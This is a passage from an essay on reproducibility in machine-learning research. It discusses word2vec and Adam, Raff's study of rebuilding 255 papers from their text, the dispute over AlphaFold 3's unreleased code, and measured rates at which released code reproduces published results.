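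His main charge is wrong. The formula above has two kinds of vector, v and v′, which Mikolov and colleagues define in their second equation as the "input" and "output" representations of a word. The mistake Bhat describes is in the many online tutorials that leave out the second vector. He is right that the paper's account of the method doesn't give the starting values. That is underspecification, although he did not test how much of his shortfall it explained. He could not have matched the paper's scores exactly in any case, since Mikolov and colleagues trained on a billion words of news from an internal Google collection.

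Documentation also took less than six years. In February 2014, *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) set out the method with separate vectors for words and contexts, and gave a reason for having two. Words rarely appear next to themselves, so the model should give "dog" a low score as a neighbour of "dog". With a single vector, that score would be the vector multiplied by itself, which can never be negative. Goldberg and Levy also listed peculiarities they had found in the code. For each word, the program picks a window size at random, from one up to a maximum such as five words on each side, instead of using a fixed window. It also deletes rare words and many of the very frequent ones before it measures the window, so the window reaches further than its size suggests.

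İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) wrote a new implementation, *kōan*, two years before Raff and Farris published. Across five tests of word similarity and analogy, their skip-gram vectors averaged 0.694, against 0.693 for Gensim, a widely used library. The method therefore works when someone else programs it. This doesn't prove that the paper is sufficient, because İrsoy and colleagues also knew the original code well enough to point to individual lines in it.

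The people who did most to explain word2vec say its code helped them understand it, which contradicts the claim that it would have been better understood without the code. Goldberg recalled in a talk, *word embeddings what, how and whither*, that reading the papers was "useless" and that "fortunately" Mikolov had released the program, which was short enough to read. He and his colleagues worked backwards from it to the reasoning. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan later showed that much of the improvement credited to methods like word2vec came from design choices and hyperparameters, and that older methods based on counting words gained about as much when given the same choices. It is hard to see how they could have found this from papers that did not describe those choices.

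Some evidence supports Raff and Farris. Mimno and Thompson found in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* that these widely used word vectors were still "poorly understood". Bhat's story also fits the forcing argument in one respect, because when he got stuck he read the code and wrote an angry post, which put less pressure on the authors than a published failure would have. But there is much better evidence that the papers were obscure than that the code made them so.

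### The Adam optimizer

Raff and Farris's other example is Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that Kingma and Ba published in 2015 and became a common default. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients, which indicate how the error would change if the weight changed, and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that weights with very large or very small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. A few lines of formulas define the rule, and many people have reimplemented it.

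Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the square root it divides by, so that it never divides by zero. If the square root is 0.001, an epsilon of 0.00000001 makes no visible difference, but an epsilon of 0.001 halves the step. According to Raff and Farris, neither the paper nor the code explains how Kingma and Ba arrived at the default values. Later researchers got large improvements by changing epsilon and by correcting how Adam handles weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training. Meanwhile, different subfields had adopted their own settings, which made later papers harder to reproduce.

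By the axiom, though, Adam succeeds, since strangers have rebuilt it many times from its description. The paper does not justify its defaults, but nobody needs that justification to reimplement Adam, and code would not normally contain it. The case supports the modest point that releasing code does not fill a gap in an explanation, but it gives no reason to withhold the code.

### Copied mistakes

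A better argument for rebuilding from text comes from word2vec's other method, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW). It reverses skip-gram by predicting a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Researchers, including word2vec's inventors, had long found CBOW faster than skip-gram but less accurate.

İrsoy and colleagues traced much of the gap to a mistake in the code. If the program averages the vectors of ten neighbours, each contributes a tenth of the average and should receive a tenth of the correction. The released C code gave each neighbour the full correction, ten times too much. The size of the error varied with the number of neighbours, which differed from word to word, so changing the learning rate could not fix it. Gensim contained the same mistake, which makes sense if Bhat is right that its programmers ported the C code so closely that they kept the variable names.

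| Implementation | Skip-gram | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Gensim, with the mistake | 0.693 | 0.646 |
| kōan, without it | 0.694 | 0.707 |

These are averages over the same five tests. On a separate task, finding names in news text, correcting the mistake raised CBOW's score from 84.4% to 87.8%, close to skip-gram's 88.2%. Results on three tests of sentence understanding were mixed. CBOW took less than a third as long to train as skip-gram, so people who chose skip-gram for its accuracy may have wasted a good deal of computing.

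Everyone who reran the C code or used Gensim got the inferior CBOW score. Because the two programs agreed, their results looked like independent confirmation that the method was weak. A programmer who worked only from the formulas would probably have derived the right correction and found that CBOW did better than its inventors had reported.

An invented example shows how informative each kind of check is. Suppose 20 of every 100 papers owe their main result to a bug in the authors' code. Suppose also that a reimplementation written from the text matches the published result 5% of the time for these papers, by coincidence or because the second programmer makes the same mistake. For the other 80 papers, it matches 80% of the time and fails the other 20% because the reimplementer makes an error or the paper leaves something out.

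Suppose somebody reimplements all 100 papers. Of the 20 with a bug, one matches and 19 don't. Of the 80 without, 64 match and 16 don't. One of the 65 matches has a bug, so a match cuts the chance of a bug from 20% to about 1.5%. Of the 35 mismatches, 19 have a bug, so a mismatch raises the chance to about 54%.

Rerunning the authors' code for the same 100 papers reveals nothing about bugs, because the code gives the published result whether or not that result is sound. The chance of a bug therefore stays at 20%.

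| Check | Chance of a bug after a match | Chance of a bug after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the authors' code | 20% | not considered here |
| Reimplementation from a good description | 1.5% | 54% |
| Reimplementation from a poor description | 3% | 28% |
| Reimplementation by someone who copies parts of the code | 13.5% | 38% |

The last two rows change one assumption each. In the first, the paper describes the method poorly, so a reimplementation of sound work matches only 40% of the time instead of 80%. Most mismatches then come from gaps in the text, and a mismatch barely raises the probability that the work is unsound above the starting 20%. In the second, the programmer looks at the authors' code whenever she is stuck, so she reproduces their bug half the time instead of 5% of the time, and a match is much weaker evidence that the work is sound.

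The calculation supports Drummond, and Raff and Farris, because a successful rerun gives no evidence about whether the code has a bug, while a matching reimplementation almost rules one out. It also makes a good text valuable in itself, because reimplementation is a far better test with one. But the same calculation supports releasing code. After a mismatch the odds are close to even, and the text can't show which program is at fault. Someone with both programs can compare them step by step until they diverge, which is how İrsoy and colleagues identified the faulty line in the C code. It is therefore best to reimplement from the text first and open the original code only afterwards, which is possible only if the code has been released.

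Real figures may be less favourable to reimplementation than the 80% assumed here. Raff and Farris cite studies from the 1990s in which Les Hatton and a colleague examined scientific programs in C and Fortran. They found more than one fault per 150 lines, and when they gave independent programs for the same algorithm identical inputs, the outputs agreed to only one significant figure. At that precision, scores of 86% and 94% both round to 90%. Machine-learning programs differ from the seismic and engineering software of thirty years ago, but if sound programs disagree even half as much, many honest reimplementations will miss a published score by more than the improvement the paper claims.

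### Know-how that nobody writes down

These arguments assume that a written description can be sufficient. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, gave a reason to doubt this in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. The scientists were experts and had access to published descriptions of the laser, but Collins found that none of them succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and talking to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough. He concluded that part of the necessary knowledge was tacit, meaning that people had it without being able to state it in full, and sometimes without knowing that they had it.

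If that holds for machine learning, authors cannot meet a demand for a sufficient text. The omitted settings described in the previous section seem to be an example, since authors often did not know which of their choices mattered.

One reply is that a training program differs from a laser because every step the computer carries out is already written down, so nothing in the method itself has to stay tacit. This is correct, but it supports the case for code more than the case for text, because the steps are written down in the program. Even the program leaves out some know-how. It records the learning rate that worked, but not the ones that failed or how its author could tell after an hour that a run was going badly. Adam's unexplained default settings are an example of this kind of know-how.

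Raff and Farris could answer that know-how stays tacit only until someone needs it in writing, and that failed attempts by strangers bring it out. The laboratories Collins studied partly support this, because the know-how did spread once people asked for it, though through personal contact rather than better articles. Huygens got what he needed from Rømer in the same way. Drummond wanted journals to make room for such exchanges. He thought Loosli and Canu's public argument with Tsang and Kwok had dealt with the problem well, and suggested that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* would do more good with a letters section than with a store of experimental output.

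A sufficient description has to work for a competent stranger with years of training, not for everybody, but authors and readers may disagree about what that stranger already knows. Goldberg and Levy allowed that the word2vec papers might be obvious to people who built language models out of neural networks. They were specialists in a neighbouring field, the one that would use word2vec most, and they struggled to work out the reasoning behind the equations. Authors can't easily find such gaps by rereading their own paper, because they fill them in from memory, so somebody else has to try to build the method from the text.

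## How often can people rebuild a method from the paper alone?

Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code, and he succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5%. Several years later, he and Farris argued that authors might explain more if they withheld their code. No other published attempt to rebuild methods by hand is nearly as large, and a 2024 survey by Raff and colleagues called this kind of work "highly understudied".

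### Raff's 255 papers

Most of the attempts in Raff's (2019) *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* were for JSAT, a machine-learning library he was writing. He had kept notes on each paper so that he could find it again when a bug turned up, and these notes made the study possible. He chose papers that interested him, each proposing at least one new algorithm. They dated from 1984 to 2017, and he first attempted them between 2012 and 2017. He allowed himself standard libraries but wrote the rest of the code himself. He excluded papers by people he knew well and any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded.

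He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. For claims about speed, he accepted the same order of magnitude, so 300 times faster was enough for a paper that reported 700 times. For comparisons with other algorithms, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to hold. If a paper reported that its method came first on 90% of tasks, his version had to come first on at least 81%. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. That rule is very loose, since it would accept a score of about 85% for the invented paper with the 94% classifier, well below the 93% of the standard method it was supposed to beat.

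The 63.5% success rate also includes papers that Raff reproduced with outside help. In 22 of the 162 successes, an author had answered his questions. If he would have failed without those answers, the rate falls to 55%. He could also look up some of the best-known algorithms in lecture notes. On the other hand, with more time he might have succeeded with some of the 93 papers he failed to reproduce. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, though he didn't work on it continuously.

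### What the successful papers had in common

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper, which took about 20 minutes per paper. Some were counts of pages, authors, references, equations, tables or graphs. Others were judgements, such as how hard the algorithm was to program or whether the paper looked intimidating at first glance. Ten of the 26 were statistically significantly related to success. The table gives the success rates for four of those ten, and for code release, which was not significantly related to success.

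| Feature | Category | Papers | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | one | 45 | 100% |
| | two or three | 78 | 90% |
| | four or five | 57 | 58% |
| | six or more | 75 | 19% |
| Pseudocode | close to real code | 17 | 82% |
| | none | 79 | 73% |
| | mostly complete outline | 102 | 66% |
| | terse list of steps | 57 | 40% |
| Hyperparameters | given | 192 | 72% |
| | partly given | 8 | 38% |
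| | not given | 55 | 38% |
| Emphasis | experiments | 80 | 83% |
| | experiments and theory | 91 | 71% |
| | theory | 84 | 37% |
| Authors' code | released | 136 | 68% |
| | not released | 119 | 59% |

Readability had the strongest relationship with successfully rebuilding a method. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had programmed the whole algorithm and had only bugs left to find. This evidence is limited because the score is partly a result of the attempt. Someone who is failing to rebuild a method rereads the paper, which lowers its readability score. The score also depends on what Raff already knew, so an author can't use it to judge in advance whether a draft is clear enough.

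Pseudocode describes an algorithm in a form halfway between prose and a program. Papers with detailed pseudocode had a high success rate, but papers with no pseudocode did better than papers with a short list of steps. Raff says such steps are terse and often refer the reader to other parts of the paper for details. About half of the papers with terse steps needed six or more readings. He thinks authors who explain an algorithm well without pseudocode have conveyed the same information in another way.

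Papers that stated their hyperparameters, or how the authors chose them, were reproduced almost twice as often as papers that didn't. This fits the reinforcement-learning experiments, in which unstated settings changed scores greatly. Papers with more tables per page were also reproduced more often, perhaps because a table, unlike a graph, gives an exact number to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. The papers Raff needed to read only once averaged 2.25 equations a page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest.

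The results for tables (p = 0.010) and equations (p = 0.004) are the weakest of the ten. With 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive, and neither result would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. Raff also tested the features one at a time, although they overlap. Theory papers may have failed more often because of the theory, or because they included less about practical settings.

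Raff rebuilt 27 of the 28 deep-learning papers he tried, the highest success rate among the larger topics. He suspects that libraries such as PyTorch, which make graphics chips easy to use, have made both new and old papers easier to reproduce. He failed with all six papers on Bayesian methods and all four on fairness, but warned that he was not an expert in every topic.

### Released code and replies from authors

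Raff's success in reproducing a paper had no significant relationship with whether its authors had released code (p = 0.213 in the main results, 0.184 in the appendix). Because he didn't use released code, this result concerns whether authors who release code write better descriptions, or worse ones because they expect readers to look in the code. It doesn't measure whether code helps the people who use it.

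Raff's results don't support the argument that withholding code leads to better descriptions. If authors who withheld code had explained their methods more fully, their papers should have been easier to rebuild, but Raff succeeded with 59% of them and with 68% of the papers that had code. The nine-point difference is too uncertain to support the opposite conclusion, because with this number of papers the true difference could be anything from about 3 points in favour of papers without code to about 21 points in favour of papers with it. Raff also excluded papers whose code he had read before succeeding. If he read code mostly when he was stuck, this removed likely failures from the group with code and may have widened the difference. Raff and Farris could reply that authors would write differently only if most of them withheld code.

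Replies from authors mattered far more than anything in the table except readability. Raff asked authors about 50 of their papers. He rebuilt the method in 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and in one of the 24 whose authors did not.

The authors' answers may not explain all of this gap. Raff notes that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying, and silence may have led him to give up sooner. Authors who reply may also write more careful papers. The 50 papers he asked about were harder than the other 205, since he rebuilt only 46% of them, compared with 68% of the rest. Still, the result resembles what Collins found in the laser laboratories. If Raff wrote mainly when he was stuck, his one success among the 24 papers whose authors did not reply suggests that a stuck reader will rarely succeed from the text alone.

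Raff regretted not recording why each attempt failed. From memory, he listed unclear notation, missing steps, missing hyperparameters, and formulas whose gradients readers had to derive themselves, where a mistake would spoil the training. He rarely suspected that a result was false or could never be reproduced, and he attributed most failures to poor descriptions of the method. However, it is hard to recognise a false result from the text alone.

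The study's main limitation is that Raff made all the attempts himself. Someone with a different education might have found other papers easy, and Raff noticed that he regularly failed to reproduce some authors' work and regularly succeeded with others', even when both had released code. He also chose papers that interested him, so his 63.5% success rate is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole.

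### How long a paper resists

A success rate counts a paper that takes four years to rebuild the same as one that takes a day. In 2019 Raff suggested measuring the time rather than just the success, and *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) did so with a method from medicine.

Survival analysis estimates how long patients live and which factors affect their survival. It can include patients who are still alive when a study ends, even though researchers know only that they survived at least that long. In Raff's version, a paper "survives" until he rebuilds it. He treats a paper he tried and failed to rebuild as not rebuilt yet, like a patient who is still alive.

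He took the start dates from his reference manager and the finish dates from the public history of his library's code. This gave him times for 90 of the 162 successes, and he dropped the other 72. The median was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 because a few papers took years. He had no times for the failures, so he assumed he had spent 218.8 days on each. When he assumed 53.5 days instead, the results were qualitatively the same.

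The model, called a Cox model, is

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ(t) is the rate at which papers are rebuilt on day t, among those not yet rebuilt. The baseline λ₀(t) can vary over time in any way. Each x is a feature of the paper, and exp(β) is the factor by which it multiplies the rate. Raff treats exp(β) as the factor by which the rebuilding time shrinks, which is exactly right only if the baseline rate is constant. Suppose that it is, and that a paper at the baseline takes 100 days on average.

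| Readings needed | Multiplier | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| one | 4.46 | 22 days |
| two or three | 2.70 | 37 days |
| four or five | 0.85 | 118 days |
| six or more | 0.27 | 370 days |

This model analyzes the features together, unlike the 2019 tests. Readability and pseudocode still mattered, and terse steps were still associated with slow attempts. The effects of hyperparameters, tables and equations were no longer significant, but this analysis used fewer papers and a different outcome, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant.

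Raff then fitted a more flexible model made of decision trees. In 80% of pairs of papers, it correctly identified the one he had rebuilt faster, compared with 73% for the simpler model and 50% for guessing. Longer papers took him less time to rebuild, up to about 35 pages, which he saw as a reason for conferences to allow more pages. Papers with released code also took less time, although he hadn't used the code. He suspects he tried harder when the authors seemed confident enough to release it.

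In the flexible model, the time needed to rebuild a paper had also been rising since 2005. But in the simpler Cox model, publication year had no effect (a multiplier of 1.00), and in 2019 he had found no relationship between a paper's year and his success. Because the trend appears in only one of the three analyses, it is weak evidence of a growing crisis.

The times are in calendar days, so they include time Raff spent on his job and other projects, and any months when he lost interest. Half the papers in the collection were failures, partly because 72 successes were dropped while all 93 failures were kept. Raff offered the results as initial evidence and asked others to record their hours. He calculated that it would take a thousand years of effort for 125 people to each repeat his eight years of work.

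### The 26% that measures something else

Raff's rate and the much lower 26% in Gundersen and Kjensmo's *State of the Art* (2018) measure different things. Gundersen and Kjensmo checked what papers documented and, as they say themselves, did not try to rebuild any. People often compare the two numbers, and Raff himself called his result "significantly better".

One study examined 400 papers from two AI conferences between 2013 and 2016, of which 325 reported experiments. It recorded whether each paper included five items that describe the method: the problem, the goal, the research method, the research questions and pseudocode. On average, papers included 26% of these items. None had all five, and 90% had two or fewer.

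The 26% is therefore the average share of boxes ticked, not the share of papers that are reproducible, and a paper could score 20% and still be easy to rebuild. The first four boxes needed an explicit mention, so a paper whose purpose was obvious but unstated got no credit for it. The five items did not include the learning rate or other hyperparameters, which belonged to a separate group about the experiment. Adding that group and another about data gave an average of 24%. Pseudocode counted whether it was detailed or terse, although Raff succeeded in 82% of attempts with detailed pseudocode and 40% with terse pseudocode.

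Documentation counts are still useful for following a trend, because a computer can make them for thousands of papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences, and estimated that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They didn't try to reproduce the papers either. They multiplied the share of papers with public data only, and the share with public data and code, by the success rates an earlier team had obtained for each kind. The rate for data-only papers came from 15 papers.

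### Forty hours or eight weeks

Those 15 papers come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. For 15 of the remaining 22, they found the data but no usable code, so they wrote their own from the text. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact its authors.

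They reproduced five of the 15 papers (33%) at least in part. For another five, their results disagreed with the paper, and for the remaining five they got no result. One of those remaining five was a paper by Quoc Le and Mikolov, the lead author of word2vec. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The famous papers in the sample are also not typical, though one might expect them to be better explained than most.

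The deadline probably accounts for much of the gap between this rate and Raff's. Twelve of the 15 attempts either used up the 40 hours or stopped because the researchers saw they couldn't get a result in time. The ban on contacting authors matters too. Gundersen and colleagues write that Raff's rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors, but the higher figure covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied.

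Across all the papers they tried, including those with code, the researchers found an ambiguous description of the implementation 12 times and missing parameters six times. The clearest warning signs of failure were a data set online that did not match the one in the paper and a paper that did not explain how the data were split for training and testing. Raff's list of reasons includes neither problem, perhaps because he accepted a result if the pattern of claims held up.

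Students at Delft University of Technology have tried with more time, working in groups of two to four for eight weeks on a paper, or about 200 to 400 hours per group. *ReproducedPapers.org* (Yildiz, Hung and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that collected 57 reproductions of 24 papers, mostly by such groups. About 40% reported success and about 40% reported failure. The students judged their own results, and only 32 of the 57 reports described a full implementation written from scratch, so the 40% success rate is a rough guide to how often people can rebuild a method from the text. AI agents have since made many more such attempts than people have.

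### Systems that need a large team

Raff failed in all ten of his attempts to rebuild papers that needed a cluster of computers, even though he had access to one. Teams with larger budgets have done better. In the best-known case, ELF OpenGo, Facebook researchers reimplemented AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. DeepMind had not released the code. In 2019 the researchers reported that their version, trained on about 2,000 graphics chips, had won all 20 of its Go games against leading professionals.

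Many groups had a reason to rebuild AlphaFold 3 at the same time. The system predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind to, including DNA and possible drugs. *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, on 8 May 2024. Its supplement contained extensive pseudocode, but Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released no code with the paper. Outsiders could use the system through a web server for non-commercial purposes.

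Within days, ten scientists sent *Nature* an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues. They complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for such molecules were among the paper's central claims. They also predicted that turning the pseudocode into a program with similar performance would take "months of effort". One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

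*Nature* replied that it weighs several factors in such decisions, including biosecurity, and may accept alternatives to code that support reproducibility, such as pseudocode (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). This position, that a sufficient description can replace code, was tested in the following months.

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs responded to the first 500 signatures by promising to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a message to users of a molecular-graphics program. The licence allows only non-commercial use, and researchers have to apply for the trained weights. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the release as the inference code, which does not cover training. Two years later, the weights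 were still available only from DeepMind, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026).

When AlphaFold 3's code was released, no outside group had rebuilt the full system. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* listed Chai-1, a model inspired by AlphaFold 3 that a company offered on a restricted web server, and a partial version from Ligo Biosciences that anyone could use. The OpenFold3 team expected to finish its version by the end of the year.

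The Ligo team's notes, *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation*, give the most specific account of what was wrong with the AlphaFold3 description, listing three points where the pseudocode did not fit related research.

The first concerns the order of two steps. AlphaFold 3 lines up the sequences of related proteins and extracts from them a table of how each pair of positions in the structure is related. Only the table goes on to the later stages. In the pseudocode, each block of this part of the network first passes information from the sequences to the table and then processes the sequences further. In the last block, that further processing never reaches the table, so it has no effect. Ligo's team swapped the steps, which matches the order in AlphaFold 2.

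The second looked like a typo that confused addition with multiplication in the formula for weighting the model's errors during training. As printed, the formula made the error at the start of training 100 to 1,000 times too large. It also gave more weight to the noisiest examples, whereas the method DeepMind had adopted calls for less.

The third was a set of missing residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Ligo's team found that training went much faster with them, but was least sure about this point because DeepMind might have left the connections out on purpose.

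The team caught all three problems without the code, which counts in favour of the written method. But it needed to know the earlier research well, and it could not confirm its guesses from the paper. It had also trained its version only on single protein chains, whose structures AlphaFold 2 could already predict, so it had not yet tested the new paper's main claims about proteins bound to other molecules.

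Later systems came much closer. *Boltz-1*, by Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, reports accuracy at the level of AlphaFold 3 for an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report on *Protenix*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, calls it a "comprehensive reproduction" and gives state-of-the-art results for proteins bound to small molecules, nucleic acids and other proteins. These results show that other groups can reach the published performance, but they are weaker evidence that the text of the AlphaFold 3 paper was sufficient. This is particularly true of Boltz-1, which uses a modified architecture and modified data processing, because a team that makes its own improvements may have replaced a part that the paper described badly.

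OpenFold3 had the strictest aim, to match AlphaFold 3 down to the last digit. Its project page called this a "bitwise reproduction", as quoted in Drug Discovery Online (2025). A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released a preview on 28 October 2025, almost 18 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the consortium had by then "painstakingly dissected" DeepMind's code, so it did not rely on the paper alone. Even with the code, OpenFold described the preview as competitive with other open models and as matching AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules.

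Goddard and Croll (2026) compared AlphaFold 3 with OpenFold 3 and Boltz 2, the successor to Boltz-1. All three often got the chemistry of small molecules wrong, for example by predicting a flat ring of carbon atoms where the input specified a puckered one. They found such errors in more than half of the molecules. OpenFold 3 could have inherited the problem from the code its makers studied, but the Boltz team had built its own system. The errors therefore probably come from the systems' shared design or training data rather than from a bug in one program.

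## How often does released code give the published result?

With released code, a reader doesn't have to rebuild the method but can still fail to get the published score. She has to obtain the program, install the software it depends on, find the data, and run the right version with the right settings. Even then, the score may vary between runs, or it may match the paper and still be wrong. For most of these steps, researchers have measured how often people fail, though usually on small samples.

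### Obtaining the program and making it run

In 2012 Christian Collberg and his colleagues thought they could defeat the analysis in a published computer-security paper, so they asked its authors for the program. Nobody replied, and when Collberg's group tried to reimplement it, they found a variable that the paper used but never defined. The authors' university could not find the source code on any of its systems, and asked for $2,263.66 to search for the authors' emails about it.

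Collberg and Proebsting (2016), in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, started from 601 papers on computer systems, a field that includes databases, compilers and operating systems. The results of 402 of these papers depended on code, according to Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*. Student assistants searched for each program, emailed the authors if they couldn't find it, and tried to build it, which means turning the source code into a program a computer can run. They did not check whether the programs gave the published results.

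The assistants obtained and built the code for 32.3% of the 402 papers within 30 minutes each. With no time limit, the figure was 48.3%, or 54.0% if one includes code that the assistants could not build but whose authors thought it should build. Some authors had lost their code in a disk crash, or the one student who could operate it had left. Others promised to send it soon and never did.

These rates depend on who does the building. The study's first version, *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues, 2013), allowed only 30 minutes per program. Computer scientists at Brown University then invited the public to check the work. On their website, *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”*, volunteers reported on 36 programs that the first version had marked as not building, and 34 of them did build. The volunteers chose which programs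 to recheck, so the others may have been more likely to truly fail. A program that builds may also fail to run, as did 21 of the 123 that the students built in the first version.

Recent machine-learning papers have not clearly done better. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) studied programs that recommend products or songs by guessing what a user is trying to do. They found 13 papers from the previous four years in leading conferences and journals, wrote to authors whose code or data was missing, and waited 30 days. They got the code running for five of the 13 (38%). A 2019 study of recommender systems managed seven of 18 (39%), according to López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*.

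Links to code can also disappear after publication. López-Moreno and colleagues give the example of Papers with Code, a website that matched papers to programs and recorded their scores. When it closed in mid-2025, many links to independent implementations were lost, because third parties had entered them and nobody else had kept a copy.

Code that once worked can also stop working because its authors didn't record which library versions they used, or because an old library doesn't run on a new graphics chip. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, list both among the common reasons why reruns fail.

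### Getting the published number

Siegel and colleagues also reviewed the reports from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a yearly event in which independent researchers try to reproduce papers from leading conferences. For 28 papers, the original authors had provided both code and data, and participants fully reproduced 18 of them (64%). For six of the other ten, participants could not get all the results even after talking to the original authors.

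Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce seven papers that came with code and succeeded at least in part with six (86%), in 8 to 40 hours each. When they had only the text and the data, they succeeded with five of 15 highly cited AI papers. The comparison favours code, but it rests on very few papers. If code made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the true rate for papers with code could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

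The standard for success was also generous. A paper counted as partly reproduced if a single experiment matched. The researchers did not finish all the experiments for any of the seven papers with code, and for one paper they completed only one of ten. In four cases they stopped because some of the code was missing. Authors had often released the code for their method but not the code that ran the experiments. The text reports one failure among the seven, but the table of individual papers marks two.

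Gundersen and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters whether code is well documented, as long as authors share it. Their data can't establish this. Nearly all attempts to reproduce papers with code succeeded, so there were almost no failures that bad documentation could explain.

Coakley and colleagues' estimate of 64% for 2024 depends on the 86% figure. If the true rate were 49%, the bottom of the range, their estimate would fall to about 40%.

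Shehzad and colleagues checked the scores more strictly by running the five recommender programs on the original data, with the authors' settings where they had them, and comparing the results with the published ones. The table shows results on one data set for each program. The score is recall, the share of the items a user chose that appear among the program's top recommendations (the first 5 for IDS4NR and the first 20 for the rest). The last column gives the best score from a handful of older, simpler methods that Shehzad and colleagues tuned themselves.

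| Program | Data set | Published | Rerun | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF | Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| KGIN | Amazon Book | 0.168 | 0.143 | 0.166 |
| IDS4NR | Amazon Music | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.160 |
| DCCF | Gowalla (another version) | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 |
| BIGCF | Gowalla (another version) | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 |

The code for DCCF and BIGCF gave almost exactly the published results. DGCF supplied one set of hyperparameters for all three data sets, and with those settings its code scored far below the published results. The same code came close to them with settings that other researchers had already found, including a batch size of 2,000 instead of 1,024. So the code was probably sound, and the authors had not released the settings that produced their results. Shehzad and colleagues never found out what was wrong with KGIN and IDS4NR, and those papers' authors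 did not help.

The measured rates vary mostly because the studies count different things.

| Papers tried | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 402 in computer systems | code obtained and built, results not checked | 48% |
| 13 on recommender systems | code obtained and running | 38% |
| The same 13 | rerun close to the published scores | 15% |
| 28 in machine learning, all with code and data | full reproduction | 64% |
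| 8 in language processing, all with code and data | reproduction | 25% |
| 7 highly cited in AI, all with code and data | at least one experiment matched | 86% |

The first three rows include papers whose authors supplied no usable code. The fifth row comes from a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde that Gundersen and colleagues cite. A reader with a complete release of code and data therefore has perhaps an even chance or better of getting the whole result, but no single study is large enough to establish this firmly.

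### Code that differs from the paper

Authors sometimes release a different program from the one they used. Collberg and Proebsting asked authors whether their published code was identical to the version behind the paper, apart from trivial bug fixes. Of the 177 who answered, 83.1% said it was, 12.4% said it wasn't but they could supply the right version, and 4.5% said it wasn't and they couldn't. Authors who answer such a survey probably keep better records than those who don't.

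*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) examines the causes of such differences in bioinformatics software. Some authors upload the wrong version or never upload a finished part of the code. Others leave out the training procedure or the data preparation steps because they don't consider them part of the software, though a reader needs both to reproduce the published result.

The difference can also be a single value. Wang and colleagues found a paper that gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while its code uses 0.001. With the help of AI agents, they recorded 238 places where a paper's code contradicts its text. No person has validated these contradictions or measured how much each one changes the score.

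Researchers disagree about whether such a case is a discrepancy. *SciCoQA* (2026), a collection of mismatches between papers and code, excludes learning rates and other hyperparameters because users can usually change them without rewriting the program. That is reasonable for checking whether the code implements the method, but less reasonable for reproducing the published score, since the reinforcement-learning experiments showed how much one setting can change a score.

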